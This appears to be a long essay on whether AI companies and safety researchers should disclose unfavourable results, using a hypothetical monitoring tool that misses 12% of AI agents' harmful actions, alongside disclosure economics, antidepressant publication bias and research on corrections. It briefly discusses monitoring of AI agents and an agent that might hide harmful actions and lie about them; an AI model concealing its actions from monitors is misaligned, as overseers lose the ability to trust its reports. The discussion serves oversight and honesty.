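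The examples meant to show that reputation can settle a decision are less convincing. Derek Shiller, another commenter, suggested that harassing AI researchers to slow their work might conceivably do good if it weren't such terrible PR. freedomandutility mentioned bribing politicians and committing fraud to raise money for charity. All of these are wrong even if nobody finds out, and freedomandutility agreed that people should avoid illegal acts even when the expected value is positive. A better test would be something honest and useful that looks bad, and publishing the 12% figure comes close.

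When a reader asked how to make such an estimate, freedomandutility suggested multiplying the number of people who would hear of an action by the share who would think worse of the movement as a result, and then by the share of those who would otherwise have got involved. To use invented numbers for the monitoring paper, suppose 200,000 people hear about it, 1% of them think worse of AI safety research, and one in a thousand of those would otherwise have joined the field. The field would then lose two recruits by publishing. If each of the three guesses could be too high or too low by a factor of three, the loss could be anywhere from 0.07 to 54 recruits. Publishing could even attract recruits overall, because some people might prefer to work for a company that reports its own failures.

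Estimating the benefits also takes guesswork, but in fewer steps. Suppose three other companies use similar tools with the same miss rate and the same 100 harmful actions a month. If the paper leads each of them to fix its tool one month sooner, 36 fewer harmful actions will go unnoticed. Losing two recruits may or may not matter more than that, and a manager who already wants to block the paper can easily choose numbers that make the recruits seem to matter more.

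Neel Nanda made a similar objection in the comments. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him on its podcast, introduces him as the head of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies why AI models do what they do. He argued that optics are so hard to weigh well, and so often weighed badly, that most people would do better to ignore them. People want to be liked, so they tend to overestimate how much criticism will hurt them. He was especially wary of the argument that even a 0.1% chance of a terrible reaction justifies not acting, because not acting could usually lead to equally unlikely disasters.

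In the monitoring case, someone could leak the finding, and the public would learn that the company knew. If that would do five times as much damage to the company's reputation as publishing, then secrecy would do more damage on average once the chance of a leak is above 20%.

freedomandutility asked why people who overweight optics couldn't simply give them less weight. Nanda answered that it is very hard to correct for a bias by the right amount, even when you know you have it. But he didn't claim that optics never matter, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Both accept that reputation has real consequences, and they differ over how well people can estimate them. On freedomandutility's view, the company should enter its embarrassment in the calculation, where the benefit to customers and other companies could well outweigh it. On the view Nanda took in 2022, the company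 would usually do better to leave the embarrassment out. Neither view gives embarrassment a veto.

The effect on colleagues is the most serious argument for considering reputation, because it gives researchers an unselfish reason to care. A careless paper can make it harder for people who had nothing to do with it to get a grant or a meeting. But those colleagues would also have no say in a decision to hide the flaw, and they would share the blame if it came out. The customers who rely on the tool would have no say either, and they would bear the risk while the flaw stayed hidden.

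### Salamon's distinction between PR and reputation

Anna Salamon (2021), in *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not*, thought that people were confusing two different activities. Her argument can be put this way:

1. People who manage PR try to predict which words or actions will upset others, and then avoid them.
2. This gives them no fixed standard to meet, so they can always find something more to worry about.
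3. They tend to become confused and fearful, and to end up saying very little.
4. People who guard a reputation try to keep to a standard and to be known for keeping to it, and they can usually judge for themselves whether they have.
5. People should therefore think about their reputation and distrust the idea of PR.

Her example of a standard came from *Game of Thrones*, where the Lannister family is known for always paying its debts. A company might similarly want to be known for telling customers what its monitoring misses. Its managers could then see that withholding the 12% figure indefinitely would break that standard, without predicting any headlines. Managers concerned with PR would have to guess how customers, reporters and politicians might react to the figure, and guess again for every draft of the announcement.

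Several readers objected that reputation also depends on how others see you. One said that honour concerns what you think of yourself, while reputation and brand are exactly what PR is about. This is a fair point about the words, and Salamon's own description includes both keeping to a standard and being known to keep to it. The two usually go together, but when nobody outside can check, a company can be known for keeping a standard it has broken. If the company hides the 12% and nobody leaks it, customers will go on believing that it tells them what its monitoring misses, and its reputation will be intact. Her advice therefore helps with an unpublished finding only if the company cares about keeping the standard for its own sake.

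The standard also has to be good. A company known for never discussing faults in its products would protect that reputation by suppressing the paper. Another reader pointed out that people have used honour to justify a lot of violence, so telling everyone to defend their honour could turn out badly.

Other readers defended professional PR. A former member of the Chartered Institute of Public Relations in Britain cited the institute's definition, in which PR means looking after reputation, and reputation depends on what an organisation does as well as what people say about it. An adviser who took this seriously might tell the company to repair the tool before worrying about the announcement. Another reader thought much PR advice amounts to not saying stupid things, which clients often need to hear, and that saying nothing is sometimes wise, such as when facing a criminal charge. Salamon's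 account is unfair to advisers like these and fits much better with the Google manager who told researchers in 2020 to strike a positive tone.

One reader thought organisations could coordinate more easily around PR than around honour, because their members may disagree deeply about what is honourable but could settle most arguments about good PR with a poll. Salamon replied that a reputation can be quite specific, such as one for making products that don't break, and that colleagues can reasonably agree on what would maintain it. She also doubted that polls would help much in a scandal, when people's reactions feed on one another, and thought organisations wouldn't defer so nervously to consultants if PR were easy to judge. Her reply works well for the monitoring tool, because staff can easily check whether the company has told customers about the 12%, though they might argue for weeks about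 whether it is behaving honourably.

Good conduct isn't always rewarded, as other replies noted. The public may punish a company for an honest report and ignore a rival that publishes nothing. Salamon partly accepted this. She expected attention to reputation to deliver most, but not all, of what people hope to get from PR, and she didn't say the rest never matters. She compared PR to a skilled but sleazy used-car salesman. You may have to deal with him if you can't get a car any other way, but you should watch carefully what he is getting you to believe. On this view, a communications office might still help word the monitoring paper after the company has decided to publish it.

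Salamon offered her claims as predictions and gave no real cases. In a later review attached to *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not*, one reader wished she had included examples from her own life. Another agreed that keeping to a standard is a bounded task, unlike trying not to upset people, but thought people should treat the claim about growing fear as a hypothesis to test on themselves.

### Hiding the drawbacks of one's own position

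Another argument against counting reputation is that withholding information harms everyone else's thinking. Jessica Taylor made this argument in a 2019 dialogue, discussed in Jeff Kaufman's *Appeals to Consequences* (2019), about an imaginary charity that rescues puppies. The charity says it saved 2,170 puppies for $1.2 million, or $553 each. Carter, one of the two speakers, has talked to former employees and calculates that it saved only 138, at about $8,700 each. Quinn replies that saying so would be bad, whether or not it's true, because the charity does good work and would lose donations.

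Taylor calls this an appeal to consequences. In logic, the term usually refers to the mistake of calling a claim false because it would be unwelcome if true. Quinn's version is more sensible because it concerns only whether to speak, but Carter objects that it is circular. Quinn assumes that the charity is good in order to show that criticism would do harm, although the criticism is itself evidence about how good the charity is. People in an AI company can make the same mistake. A manager might say that the monitoring paper should not be published because it would damage the safety team, which does valuable work. But if the team's main tool misses 12% of harmful actions, the team's work is less effective than outsiders suppose, and they need to know that to decide how much support it deserves.

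Carter also argues more generally that people rely on facts others have reported to judge whether a statement will do harm. If everyone hides the facts that hurt their own cause, everyone is judging harm from bad information and has little reason to trust the conclusion that silence is best. Objections like Quinn's also make it too easy to silence people, because claiming that a finding will hurt a good cause takes a few seconds, while showing that it won't may take hours.

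In the dialogue, Carter lets individuals keep quiet and allows general rules against revealing some kinds of fact, such as private details of people's lives. People can consider consequences when they write such a rule, and then don't have to argue about them each time someone wants to speak. Under this approach, an AI company could have a standing rule that the details of a security flaw stay private until it is fixed, but a manager couldn't object to a particular paper on the grounds that it will look bad.

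Kaufman thought the puppy example made the question too easy, because exposing the charity's real results would plainly do good. He proposed a harder case. A researcher runs a small study of a new vaccine for infants and finds more autism among the children who received it. Many people already believe in a false link between vaccines and autism. If newspapers announce that scientists have finally admitted the link, fewer parents will vaccinate their children against other diseases, and some people will die of measles. Kaufman thought the researcher should tell regulators and other scientists and look for money to run a larger study, but should stay away from the mainstream press. Taylor answered that the researcher should first treat the result as some evidence about whether the accepted view is right, and only then think about the harm of announcing it.

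The weaker the monitoring paper's evidence, the more this caution applies to it. If the 12% came from only 50 planted actions, the company could reasonably show the result to outside testers and repeat the experiment before publishing. If it came from 5,000, publishing would be much less likely to spread a false belief. The possible harms also differ greatly, since measles kills people, whereas customers who overreact to a 12% miss rate will mostly cost the company money. Kaufman thinks people can say almost anything in a public post if it is long, dull or informal enough, unless they are very well known or the subject is explosive. Both exceptions probably apply to a frontier company.

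In a later exchange, a participant who accepted some caution in public drew a useful distinction between statements that cause trouble because listeners misunderstand them and statements that cause trouble because listeners understand them. In either case, the trouble can be for the speaker or for whatever the speaker is promoting. The table applies this to a company that sells a monitoring tool and argues that monitoring makes AI agents safe to use.

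| | Trouble for the company | Trouble for its argument about monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Readers misunderstand the paper | They think the company knew about the flaw when it sold the tool | They conclude that monitoring AI agents is useless |
| Readers understand the paper | They buy a better tool from a competitor | They decide that monitoring alone does not make agents safe enough |

The participant thought it acceptable to speak carefully to avoid either kind of misunderstanding, or to avoid personal trouble from being understood. But they considered it a breach of integrity, and damaging to a shared resource, to hold something back because people would understand it and rightly think less of your proposal. For a company, holding something back to avoid trouble from being understood is suspect too. An individual might reasonably keep an opinion private to avoid harassment, but customers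 who buy a better tool after reading a company's paper have learned something true about its product.

Lukas Gloor had made a similar distinction in the discussion of freedomandutility's post. He wrote that if well-informed people who share your values think a decision is bad, there is no need to call the problem optics, because the decision is just bad. In his view, "optics" should refer to the reactions of people who lack information or have different values.

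The premise that authors answer for foreseeable effects applies to misunderstandings, which authors can often prevent by writing clearly. In the monitoring paper, the authors could say when the company discovered the flaw, and that the tool still catches 88% of harmful actions. They are partly to blame if they leave out these facts and readers are misled. But however clearly the paper is written, customers will learn that the tool is worse than they thought, and the company could prevent that only by removing or obscuring the figure. In practice, however, a manager can almost always claim, perhaps sincerely, to be worried about misunderstanding.

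### Accepting silence in return for influence

Some researchers inside AI companies take a position between these two. They don't think public reaction should decide what is true or worth studying, but they limit what they say in public to keep their influence within the company. Nanda defended this choice in a 2025 online debate about whether safety researchers at the leading companies should publicly call for a ban on building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

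Nanda thought a ban was unlikely to be adopted, so he had little desire to campaign for one. He also thought outspoken public statements could make it harder for him to improve safety at Google DeepMind. He said companies let employees talk to journalists only while they trust them not to cause embarrassing headlines, and press offices often insist on the right to edit a podcast before it appears. A researcher who ignores these expectations will probably lose permission to speak. He was more worried that senior executives would start to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers and stop listening to them. The case for counting reputation includes the same concern for colleagues, but there the audience is the public rather than executives.

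In 2022 Nanda had been much more sceptical about weighing optics, but the two views are compatible, because someone who deals with the same few executives for years can predict their reactions far better than anyone can predict the public's.

In interviews, he tries to say only true things and to avoid subjects on which he can't say anything worthwhile. He acknowledged that someone who took a recent podcast appearance as his full opinion might draw false conclusions, and he called this a real drawback that he thought worth accepting. He thinks audiences should assume that anyone who represents a large company in public is holding something back.

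His critics thought he underestimated the downside. Companies point to their safety researchers as a reason to trust them, so when those researchers sound calm, policymakers may conclude that the danger is under control. The original proposal added that outsiders can't tell a researcher who stays quiet to gain influence from one who stays quiet to keep a good salary. It also warned that people who join a company to change it may gradually give up their aims through small compromises that each seem sensible at the time.

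It is also hard to know how much silence the companies demand. One person who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind remembered a vague fear of speaking publicly, though in hindsight there often seemed to be nothing specific worth fearing. That resembles the process Salamon described. An Anthropic employee said in the same debate that a worldwide halt to AI progress would be better than the present course, and that saying such things inside the company brought little social penalty, though other companies might be different. These are only two people's impressions, but they suggest that some researchers may be holding back more than their employers require.

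The debate was about opinions on policy, and the trade is harder to defend when the silence is about a research finding. Other people can make the case for a ban just as well as Nanda could, and some famous scientists already do, but nobody outside the company can report that its tool misses 12% of harmful actions. Nanda recommended internal memos and messages over public statements for changing a company's culture. A memo might well get the monitoring tool repaired, but it wouldn't help customers or other companies with the same flaw.

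Suppose an interviewer asks one of the researchers how well the company watches its AI agents. The researcher could follow Nanda's practice and change the subject without saying anything false. Listeners who know that this person works on the monitoring tool may still assume that it works, and some may rely on it. They would be taking on a risk for the sake of the researcher's influence, without having agreed to it. This is fairer if the researcher has obtained something definite for them in return, such as a date for the repair and permission to publish the figure after the repair is done.

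## What happens to trust when unfavourable results are withheld or disclosed?

When a company says nothing about the faults in its monitoring tool, customers have to decide what the silence means. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly in markets where sellers know more than buyers. In theory, silence can make buyers so suspicious that a seller gains nothing by hiding a bad result, but people in experiments are usually less suspicious than the theory predicts.

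### Why silence can look worse than the truth

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately described a process now called unravelling. For example, five companies might have monitoring tools that miss 2%, 6%, 12%, 20% and 30% of harmful actions. Customers know these figures and know that every company has measured its own tool, but they don't know which figure belongs to which company. If all five stay silent, customers can only assume that each tool misses the average of 14%.

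The companies at 2%, 6% and 12% would look better if they published, so they do. Customers can then work out that a company that hasn't published must be at 20% or 30%, which averages 25%, so the company at 20% also gains by publishing. That leaves only the company at 30%, and customers can infer its figure even if it doesn't publish.

If things worked this way, the company with the 12% miss rate would publish without being required to. But the argument needs strong assumptions. Publishing must cost nothing, and customers must be able to check the figures, know that each company has one, and draw the right conclusion when a company withholds its figure.

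### When readers don't know whether a result exists

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye modelled disclosure when the sender may have no evidence. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises his model, someone who has evidence can either disclose it truthfully or pretend to have none. Unravelling then fails because a person who really has no evidence cannot prove that they have none.

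Suppose only half of the companies selling monitoring tools have tested them, and those that find miss rates of 20% or 30% don't publish. Out of every ten companies, five have run no test and have tools that miss 14% on average, and two are withholding results that average 25%. Customers who reason correctly will expect a silent company's tool to miss about 17%. A company at 12% still does better by publishing, but companies at 20% and 30% do better by staying silent, because customers can't tell them from companies that never tested. If a company has already told customers that its monitoring works, as in the case that opened this report, they probably expect a figure far below 17%, so the company may do better by staying silent even at 12%.

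Companies do publish some of their bad results, so a more realistic sum lets them withhold only a share. Suppose a company runs a particular study with probability 0.5, the result is bad with probability 0.4, and the company withholds bad results 75% of the time but always publishes good ones. An outsider who sees nothing can reason as follows:

- The company ran the study, got a bad result and withheld it: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.15.
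- The company never ran the study: 0.5.
- Silence of either sort: 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65.
- The chance that silence hides a bad result: 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23%.

In 77% of such silences the company has nothing to hide, and a company that never ran the study comes under the same suspicion as one that withheld the results. That percentage depends heavily on how likely the company was to run the study.

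| Chance that the company ran the study | Chance that its silence hides a bad result |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 100% | 100% |

When employees tell reporters about an unpublished study, as some did with the projects OpenAI reportedly dropped, outsiders move towards the bottom of this table. A company that wants to avoid suspicion therefore has a reason to keep even a study's existence private. It has much less reason to worry about what share of its bad results it withholds. If the company in the example withheld all of them instead of 75%, the chance that it was hiding a bad result when it stayed silent would rise only from 23% to 29%.

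*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) offers one explanation for why anyone would publish the other 25%. Disclosure may greatly harm one sender and even benefit another, and outsiders can't see which. This uncertainty can lead senders to disclose unfavourable news regularly. At an AI company, for instance, managers might know that a bad result is about to leak, or that a large customer has asked for it in confidence and will see it anyway.

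All of this assumes that readers work out what a missing result implies. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders seem to have expected this, because their beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. Customers of an AI company get little feedback of this kind, since withheld results usually stay withheld.

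### Choosing which tests to publish

A company can also publish a lot and still mislead people by choosing which results to release. Suppose an AI system is unsafe, and the company runs five independent tests on it, each with a 20% chance of a false "safe" result. The chance that all five find the problem is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is about a 67% chance that at least one result will be "safe", and the company can publish that one. The published report may be entirely accurate and the test well designed.

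How much a reader should discount the report depends on the number of tests. Take a reader who at first thinks the system equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and assume for simplicity that a safe system passes every test. If the company ran one test and would have published it whatever the result, a favourable report leaves a 17% chance that the system is unsafe. If the company ran five and published a favourable one, the chance is 40%. With ten tests it is 47%, and the report has told the reader almost nothing. (Real tests of one system are rarely independent. If all five share a blind spot, a lone false "safe" becomes less likely, but the company is more likely to get five of them.)

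Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in an experiment, reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. A sender saw the true state and noisy signals about it, and could show some of the signals to a receiver but could not fake any. Receivers did better the closer their guess was to the truth, while senders did better the higher the guess, whatever the truth was. Senders could show one signal in some rounds and three in others, chosen from a pool that held either no more signals than they could show, or 10, or 50.

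When senders had no more signals than they could show, they often concealed unfavourable ones. When they had more, they had little need to conceal anything, because they could nearly always find something favourable to show. Receivers trusted the evidence less when senders had more to choose from, but they still guessed too high. Their mistakes were about as large with selected evidence as with concealed evidence, though selection did more damage overall because it was much more common.

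A minority of senders behaved better than the theory predicts. When the truth was unfavourable, they consistently withheld the flattering signals they had, so receivers could learn more from senders as a group. Some researchers at AI companies are probably like this too, though someone who wants to publish a misleading test may overrule a researcher who would rather not.

Farina and colleagues told receivers in the experiment how large the pool of evidence was, so that any mistakes would come from misreading selected evidence and not from misjudging how much evidence there was. Readers of a company's safety report seldom know how many tests the company ran, so they probably make larger mistakes.

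### What selective publication did to the record on antidepressants

Nobody has measured how much selective publication distorts AI safety research, because nobody outside the companies has a full list of their studies. Medicine has something close to such a list, because drug companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in applying to sell a drug. They must state their methods in advance and later report the results, including the raw data.

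Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, checked the journal articles available to doctors against the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They searched for an article about each trial and, when they found none, wrote to the drug's maker. They then compared the main result in each article with the FDA's judgement of the trial.

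| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article gave a positive result instead | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read all 51 articles would have seen positive results in 48 (94%), whereas the FDA judged 51% of the trials to be positive. In the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's conclusions, the result that the company had named in advance as the main one was not statistically significant. These articles presented a different, favourable result as the main one, and nine left out the original result altogether. An AI company could do something similar by testing how many harmful actions its monitor misses and then reporting how quickly the monitor works instead.

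Selective publication also made the drugs look stronger than they were. Turner and colleagues measured each drug's benefit as the average difference in scores between patients on the drug and those on a placebo, divided by the spread of the scores. Across all the trials, this was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of 32%. The drugs worked better than a placebo on average, but by less than doctors had reason to think. The exaggeration ranged from 11% to 69% depending on the drug, which would also have misled doctors choosing among them.

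A later analysis, *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, found that 32 of 74 antidepressant trials had no article of their own. Only nine of these were completely unpublished, and the other 23 had appeared in articles that combined several trials. For trials that appeared only in combined articles, readers could find a separate result for the original question, whether the drug beat a placebo, in just 22% of cases. A company could therefore truthfully say that it had published a trial's data even though readers could not tell that the trial had failed.

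Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit papers or journal editors had rejected them. AI companies have less excuse for withholding results, because they can publish without an editor's approval.

Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that were not positive, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs (on a slightly different count of the older trials). The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. Public registration of trials had become mandatory in the meantime, which probably helped, though attitudes had also changed. With so few drugs and companies compared, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

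These studies show how badly selective publication can distort what readers believe, but not how much trust a company loses when people discover that it withheld unfavourable results, or how much it would have kept by disclosing them.

### What people think of those who admit a fault

Lawyers sometimes reveal a damaging fact about their own client before the other side can raise it, a tactic called stealing thunder. Psychologists have tested it on mock juries and generally found that it reduces the damage. But the jurors in these experiments would have heard the fact anyway, so the lawyer could only choose whether to reveal it first. A company with an unpublished finding can also say nothing and hope that nobody finds out.

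Research on scientists bears more directly on the decision to publish. Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, surveyed 4,786 American adults about an imaginary Researcher X, who had found an interesting result and published it. Respondents rated X's ability and ethics compared with other researchers, and judged how likely the result was to be true. They then gave new ratings after reading about various things that might have happened next. The table shows some of the changes in ratings, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

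| What happened next | Ability | Ethics | Truth of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another researcher repeated the study successfully | +0.27 | +0.28 | +0.57 |
| X repeated it, failed, and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 | Fell |
| X repeated it, failed, and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 | Fell |
| X never checked and moved on to other questions | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.24 |

Publishing the failure made X look more ethical than having the result confirmed by someone else did, and better than at the start, when respondents knew of no failure. Respondents who read that X had dismissed a failure knew about it, but most audiences would not. A researcher who successfully hides a failure keeps the reputation they started with. If the survey is a good guide, admitting the failure would therefore be better for their reputation than successfully hiding it.

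But respondents also became less confident in the result itself. Customers of a company that publishes the 12% figure might likewise think better of its honesty but worse of its tool, and some would buy a different one. A scientist's career depends in large part on being thought honest and capable, while a company depends on selling its tool.

Ebersole and colleagues put the same questions to 428 undergraduates and 313 psychology researchers and got similar answers, though neither sample was representative. The researchers were more forgiving of X for moving on. On another set of questions, they thought a scientist with boring but certain results was better and more ethical than one with exciting but uncertain results. They also thought the scientist with exciting results was more likely to get and keep a job. Scientists may therefore gain little in practice from conduct that survey respondents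 approve of. The scenarios also left out the complications of a real case, such as X's earlier record or the suspicion that a critic was biased.

*The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, a 2015 study by Fetterman and Sassenberg, notes that experiments in the 1970s found that being wrong in public could damage a person's reputation. It still concludes that scientists should not worry too much about admitting a mistake.

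Evidence from real careers supports a similar conclusion. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) examined whether a journal's retraction of one paper, its formal withdrawal as unreliable, led other researchers to cite the same authors' earlier, unretracted papers less often. They compared each of 45,039 earlier papers by 1,737 authors with two papers from the same field and year that had nearly the same citation history, to show what would probably have happened without the retraction.

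When someone other than the authors had reported the problem that led to a retraction, citations to each of the authors' earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year. The loss was 4.7% in the first two years and grew to 12.5% after five years or more. When the authors had reported the problem themselves, there was no statistically significant loss. Self-reporting seems to have protected the authors' other work but not the retracted paper, whose citations fell by more than 80% either way. The benefit was considerable because each author had about 26 earlier papers, and after a retraction that someone else had prompted, those papers together lost nearly as many citations a year as the retracted paper did.

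Lu and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may be readier to report an honest slip than a fraud, so the errors that authors reported themselves could have been more innocent. If so, other researchers may have been responding mainly to the kind of error rather than to the confession. Authors reported the problem in only 22% of retractions, so the estimate for self-reported cases is also less precise. Mistakes that nobody discovered don't appear in the data, so the study can't show whether a scientist who is sure of not being caught should own up.

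### AI companies that published bad news

Saunders describes two of the unfavourable studies that Anthropic has published. One, from January 2026, found that some people had let Claude, the company's AI model, make very personal decisions for them and later regretted it. "You made me do stupid things," one user told Claude. The other was an experiment with junior engineers. Those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, did not finish their tasks much faster, and they did worse on a quiz about the work afterwards.

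There isn't enough evidence to conclude that these studies earned Anthropic trust, or that OpenAI lost trust through the studies it reportedly dropped. Saunders compares what the two companies publish and doesn't measure what people think of them. Even if a poll found that people trusted Anthropic more, the two studies might explain very little of the gap, because the companies differ in many other ways, including their products, customers and histories. Anthropic also chose what to release. If it published these results because it expected them to do little harm, their mild consequences don't show what would happen to a company that published something worse.

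The security incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 are harder still to learn from. Because the incidents had outside victims, the news would often have come out anyway. A company that reports a break-in before anyone else has noticed it gives people some reason to think it would report the next one. Confirming what a newspaper has already printed gives them much less reason, because a denial would probably have failed. Telling the victims late is even worse, because they needed that time to protect themselves.

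But comparing companies that came forward early with those that waited would probably exaggerate the benefit of speed. A minor incident is easier to admit quickly and would have damaged trust less anyway. Lu and colleagues had the same difficulty with innocent errors, though they had hundreds of retractions to work with. A better test would be an experiment in which potential customers read about the 12% flaw in a company announcement, in a newspaper exposé, or not at all. The flaw would then be equally serious in every version, though what people say in a survey is an imperfect guide to what they buy.

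### Is candour just marketing?

Saunders says that Anthropic has built its brand partly on publishing bad results, and calls this "a strategic posture". He is probably right, but a strategic motive doesn't make the results any less true. An engineering manager deciding whether to buy Claude Code for junior staff can use the finding about their understanding of the work, whatever Anthropic's reasons for releasing it. In the unravelling argument, every company publishes out of self-interest, and customers end up fully informed.

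The charge is stronger when it concerns what the company hasn't published. In the earlier calculation, readers thought the company withheld 75% of its bad results, so when it reported none, there was a 23% chance that it was hiding one. If it becomes known for withholding only 25%, readers will put that chance at 9%. They will worry less about everything it doesn't mention, which is fair if the reputation is accurate. But a company could earn that reputation by publishing minor faults and then use it to hide a serious one.

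People may not be on their guard against selective disclosure. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders could disclose either one attribute or two. When they could disclose two, they disclosed more unfavourable information, because they expected that revealing only one would make receivers suspicious about the other. Receivers did not become more suspicious, so the senders were more candid than they needed to be. A company that understood its audience better could reveal one fault and withhold the next without raising much suspicion.

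Publishing a fault is better evidence of a company's honesty when doing so harms the company. The experiment with junior engineers meets this standard fairly well, since saving time is one of the main reasons to pay for a programming tool. The study of regretted decisions is harder to judge. It could attract critics and regulators, but people may well rely on other companies' chatbots in the same way, and readers who blame AI in general will not hold it against Anthropic in particular.

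A reputation for candour also gives a company more to lose. If Anthropic suppressed a serious finding and it leaked, the public would probably be harsher on Anthropic than on a company that had never promised much. This risk may keep a company honest about findings that many employees know of, but it does less when only a few know. According to Saunders, the results of an internal survey of Anthropic's employees leaked in April 2026. Few companies publish their staff surveys, so Anthropic's not publishing this one is weak evidence that it was hiding anything. But readers can believe what Anthropic reported about its engineers and users without assuming that it would have reported everything else.

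## When is a weak safety idea worth refuting in public?

Like companies, safety researchers often keep quiet about faults. They read a colleague's proposal, decide that it can't work, and say nothing. They may have good reasons. A refutation, meaning a public argument that a proposal or finding fails, takes time, can hurt people, and may draw attention to a proposal that few would otherwise have read.

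Suppose a newcomer to the field writes a post suggesting a cheap replacement for a company's monitoring tool. After each task, the company would ask the AI agent whether it had done anything harmful. Experienced researchers see within a minute that an agent willing to hide a harmful action might also lie about it, but the post attracts 600 supporters, and some of them start building on the idea.

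### What a refutation costs

A critic can see the flaw in a minute but needs much longer to persuade people who don't see it. The critic has to work out how the author imagines the scheme working, answer replies, and then address the revised version, in which the company asks the agent twice. In one online debate about alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), a commenter guessed that the field would eventually throw out more than 80% of its present output. If that is roughly right, critics don't have time to refute all the work that will be discarded.

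A refutation can also discourage newcomers. Someone whose first post draws a long rebuttal from a famous researcher may not write a second, and others may learn to propose only what famous researchers already like. Another forum participant described a possible loop in which research counts as good if high-status researchers approve of it, and people gain status by doing research that counts as good.

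Hostility between groups is another consideration. Slate Star Codex's *Against Interminable Arguments* (2016) describes a scene in *Fiddler on the Roof* where a village is peaceful until somebody mentions an old quarrel over whether an animal was a horse or a mule, and everyone starts shouting again. AI safety has similar quarrels. After a public debate among prominent AI scientists, one commenter wrote that anyone stupid enough to argue as some of them had might not be smart enough to build anything dangerous. The comment soon disappeared from the Alignment Forum, a site for specialist discussion.

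Someone who apparently helped to run the site replied that there was a valid objection behind the insult. But an objection to the foundations of someone's work can look much like low-effort criticism, because the critic posts a quick pointer without the long explanation that might persuade the other side. Researchers in many AI safety programmes see one another's programmes as fundamentally mistaken. If everyone said so under every post, the forum could keep only one programme's researchers happy.

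Finally, frequent refutations can make the field look disorganised. Another commenter thought machine-learning engineers could reasonably ignore alignment research, because researchers in the field had disagreed for years about the basics and their theories had produced few distinctive predictions. But that impression is only partly a cost of refutation. If researchers do disagree about the basics, engineers who notice have understood the field correctly, and hiding the arguments would mislead them.

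### What silence costs

If nobody explains why asking the agent is a weak safety idea, other newcomers will propose it and spend months on it. In 2022, a forum editor gave this reason for promoting a critique of several alignment plans. If researchers politely left one another alone, the editor wrote, many of them could waste a lot of time with nothing to make them reconsider.

Silence can also falsely reassure decision-makers. Suppose people at a company read the post, see no objections, and replace their monitoring tool with the question. If the tool caught 88 of every 100 harmful actions and the agent admits to only 40, the number missed will rise from 12 to 60. Few readers have that much influence, but one who does may do more harm by believing the idea than hundreds of forum users.

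Outsiders may also judge the field by its weakest work. A policymaker's adviser who finds the post with 600 supporters and no rebuttal could reasonably conclude that safety researchers think the idea is good. The adviser would learn otherwise from a refutation, even if it also showed that safety researchers often disagree.

### Do corrections spread the ideas they correct?

Misinformation researchers have studied two ways a correction might backfire. People who already believe a claim might believe it more strongly, or people who had never heard it might start to believe it.

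The first fear comes largely from Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who reported in 2010 that conservatives became more convinced that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after reading that nobody had found any. Mind Hacks' *the backfire effect is elusive* (2018) points out that if such effects were common, correcting a falsehood could be worse than useless. But the evidence was thin. Graph Paper Diaries' *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire Effect”* notes that the early work relied on 130 college students, about a quarter of them conservative, when the Iraq War was constantly in the news.

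In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) looked on a much larger scale for cases where a correction strengthens the false belief. They eventually tested 52 issues on about 10,100 people and found no consistent sign of the effect. They told the journalism outlet Poynter (2016) that people across the political spectrum generally moved at least some of the way towards the facts. People were especially willing to accept a correction that contradicted the other side. A refutation may therefore be accepted most readily by readers who already dislike the idea's supporters, rather than by the readers the critic most needs to persuade.

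The second fear matters more for an obscure proposal. That fear rested mainly on an unpublished study of a flyer listing myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading it, people misremembered many of the myths as facts. But when other researchers tested the same flyer, it reduced readers' misconceptions more than a version without the myths did. Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues also found that people still believed false claims less after a correction than they had at the start, even among elderly people tested up to three weeks later.

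Those studies mostly used claims that people could have come across before. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) used claims that hardly anyone knew. Some participants saw each false claim only once, with the word "FALSE" and a red cross beside it, while others never saw it. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed with statements that would make sense if the claim were true, so higher scores mean that they reasoned more as if they believed it. In the third experiment, participants also had to remember a pattern of dots while reading.

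| Experiment | Never saw the claim | Saw only the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (371 people), after a week | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| 2 (939 people), immediately | 5.01 | 3.65 |
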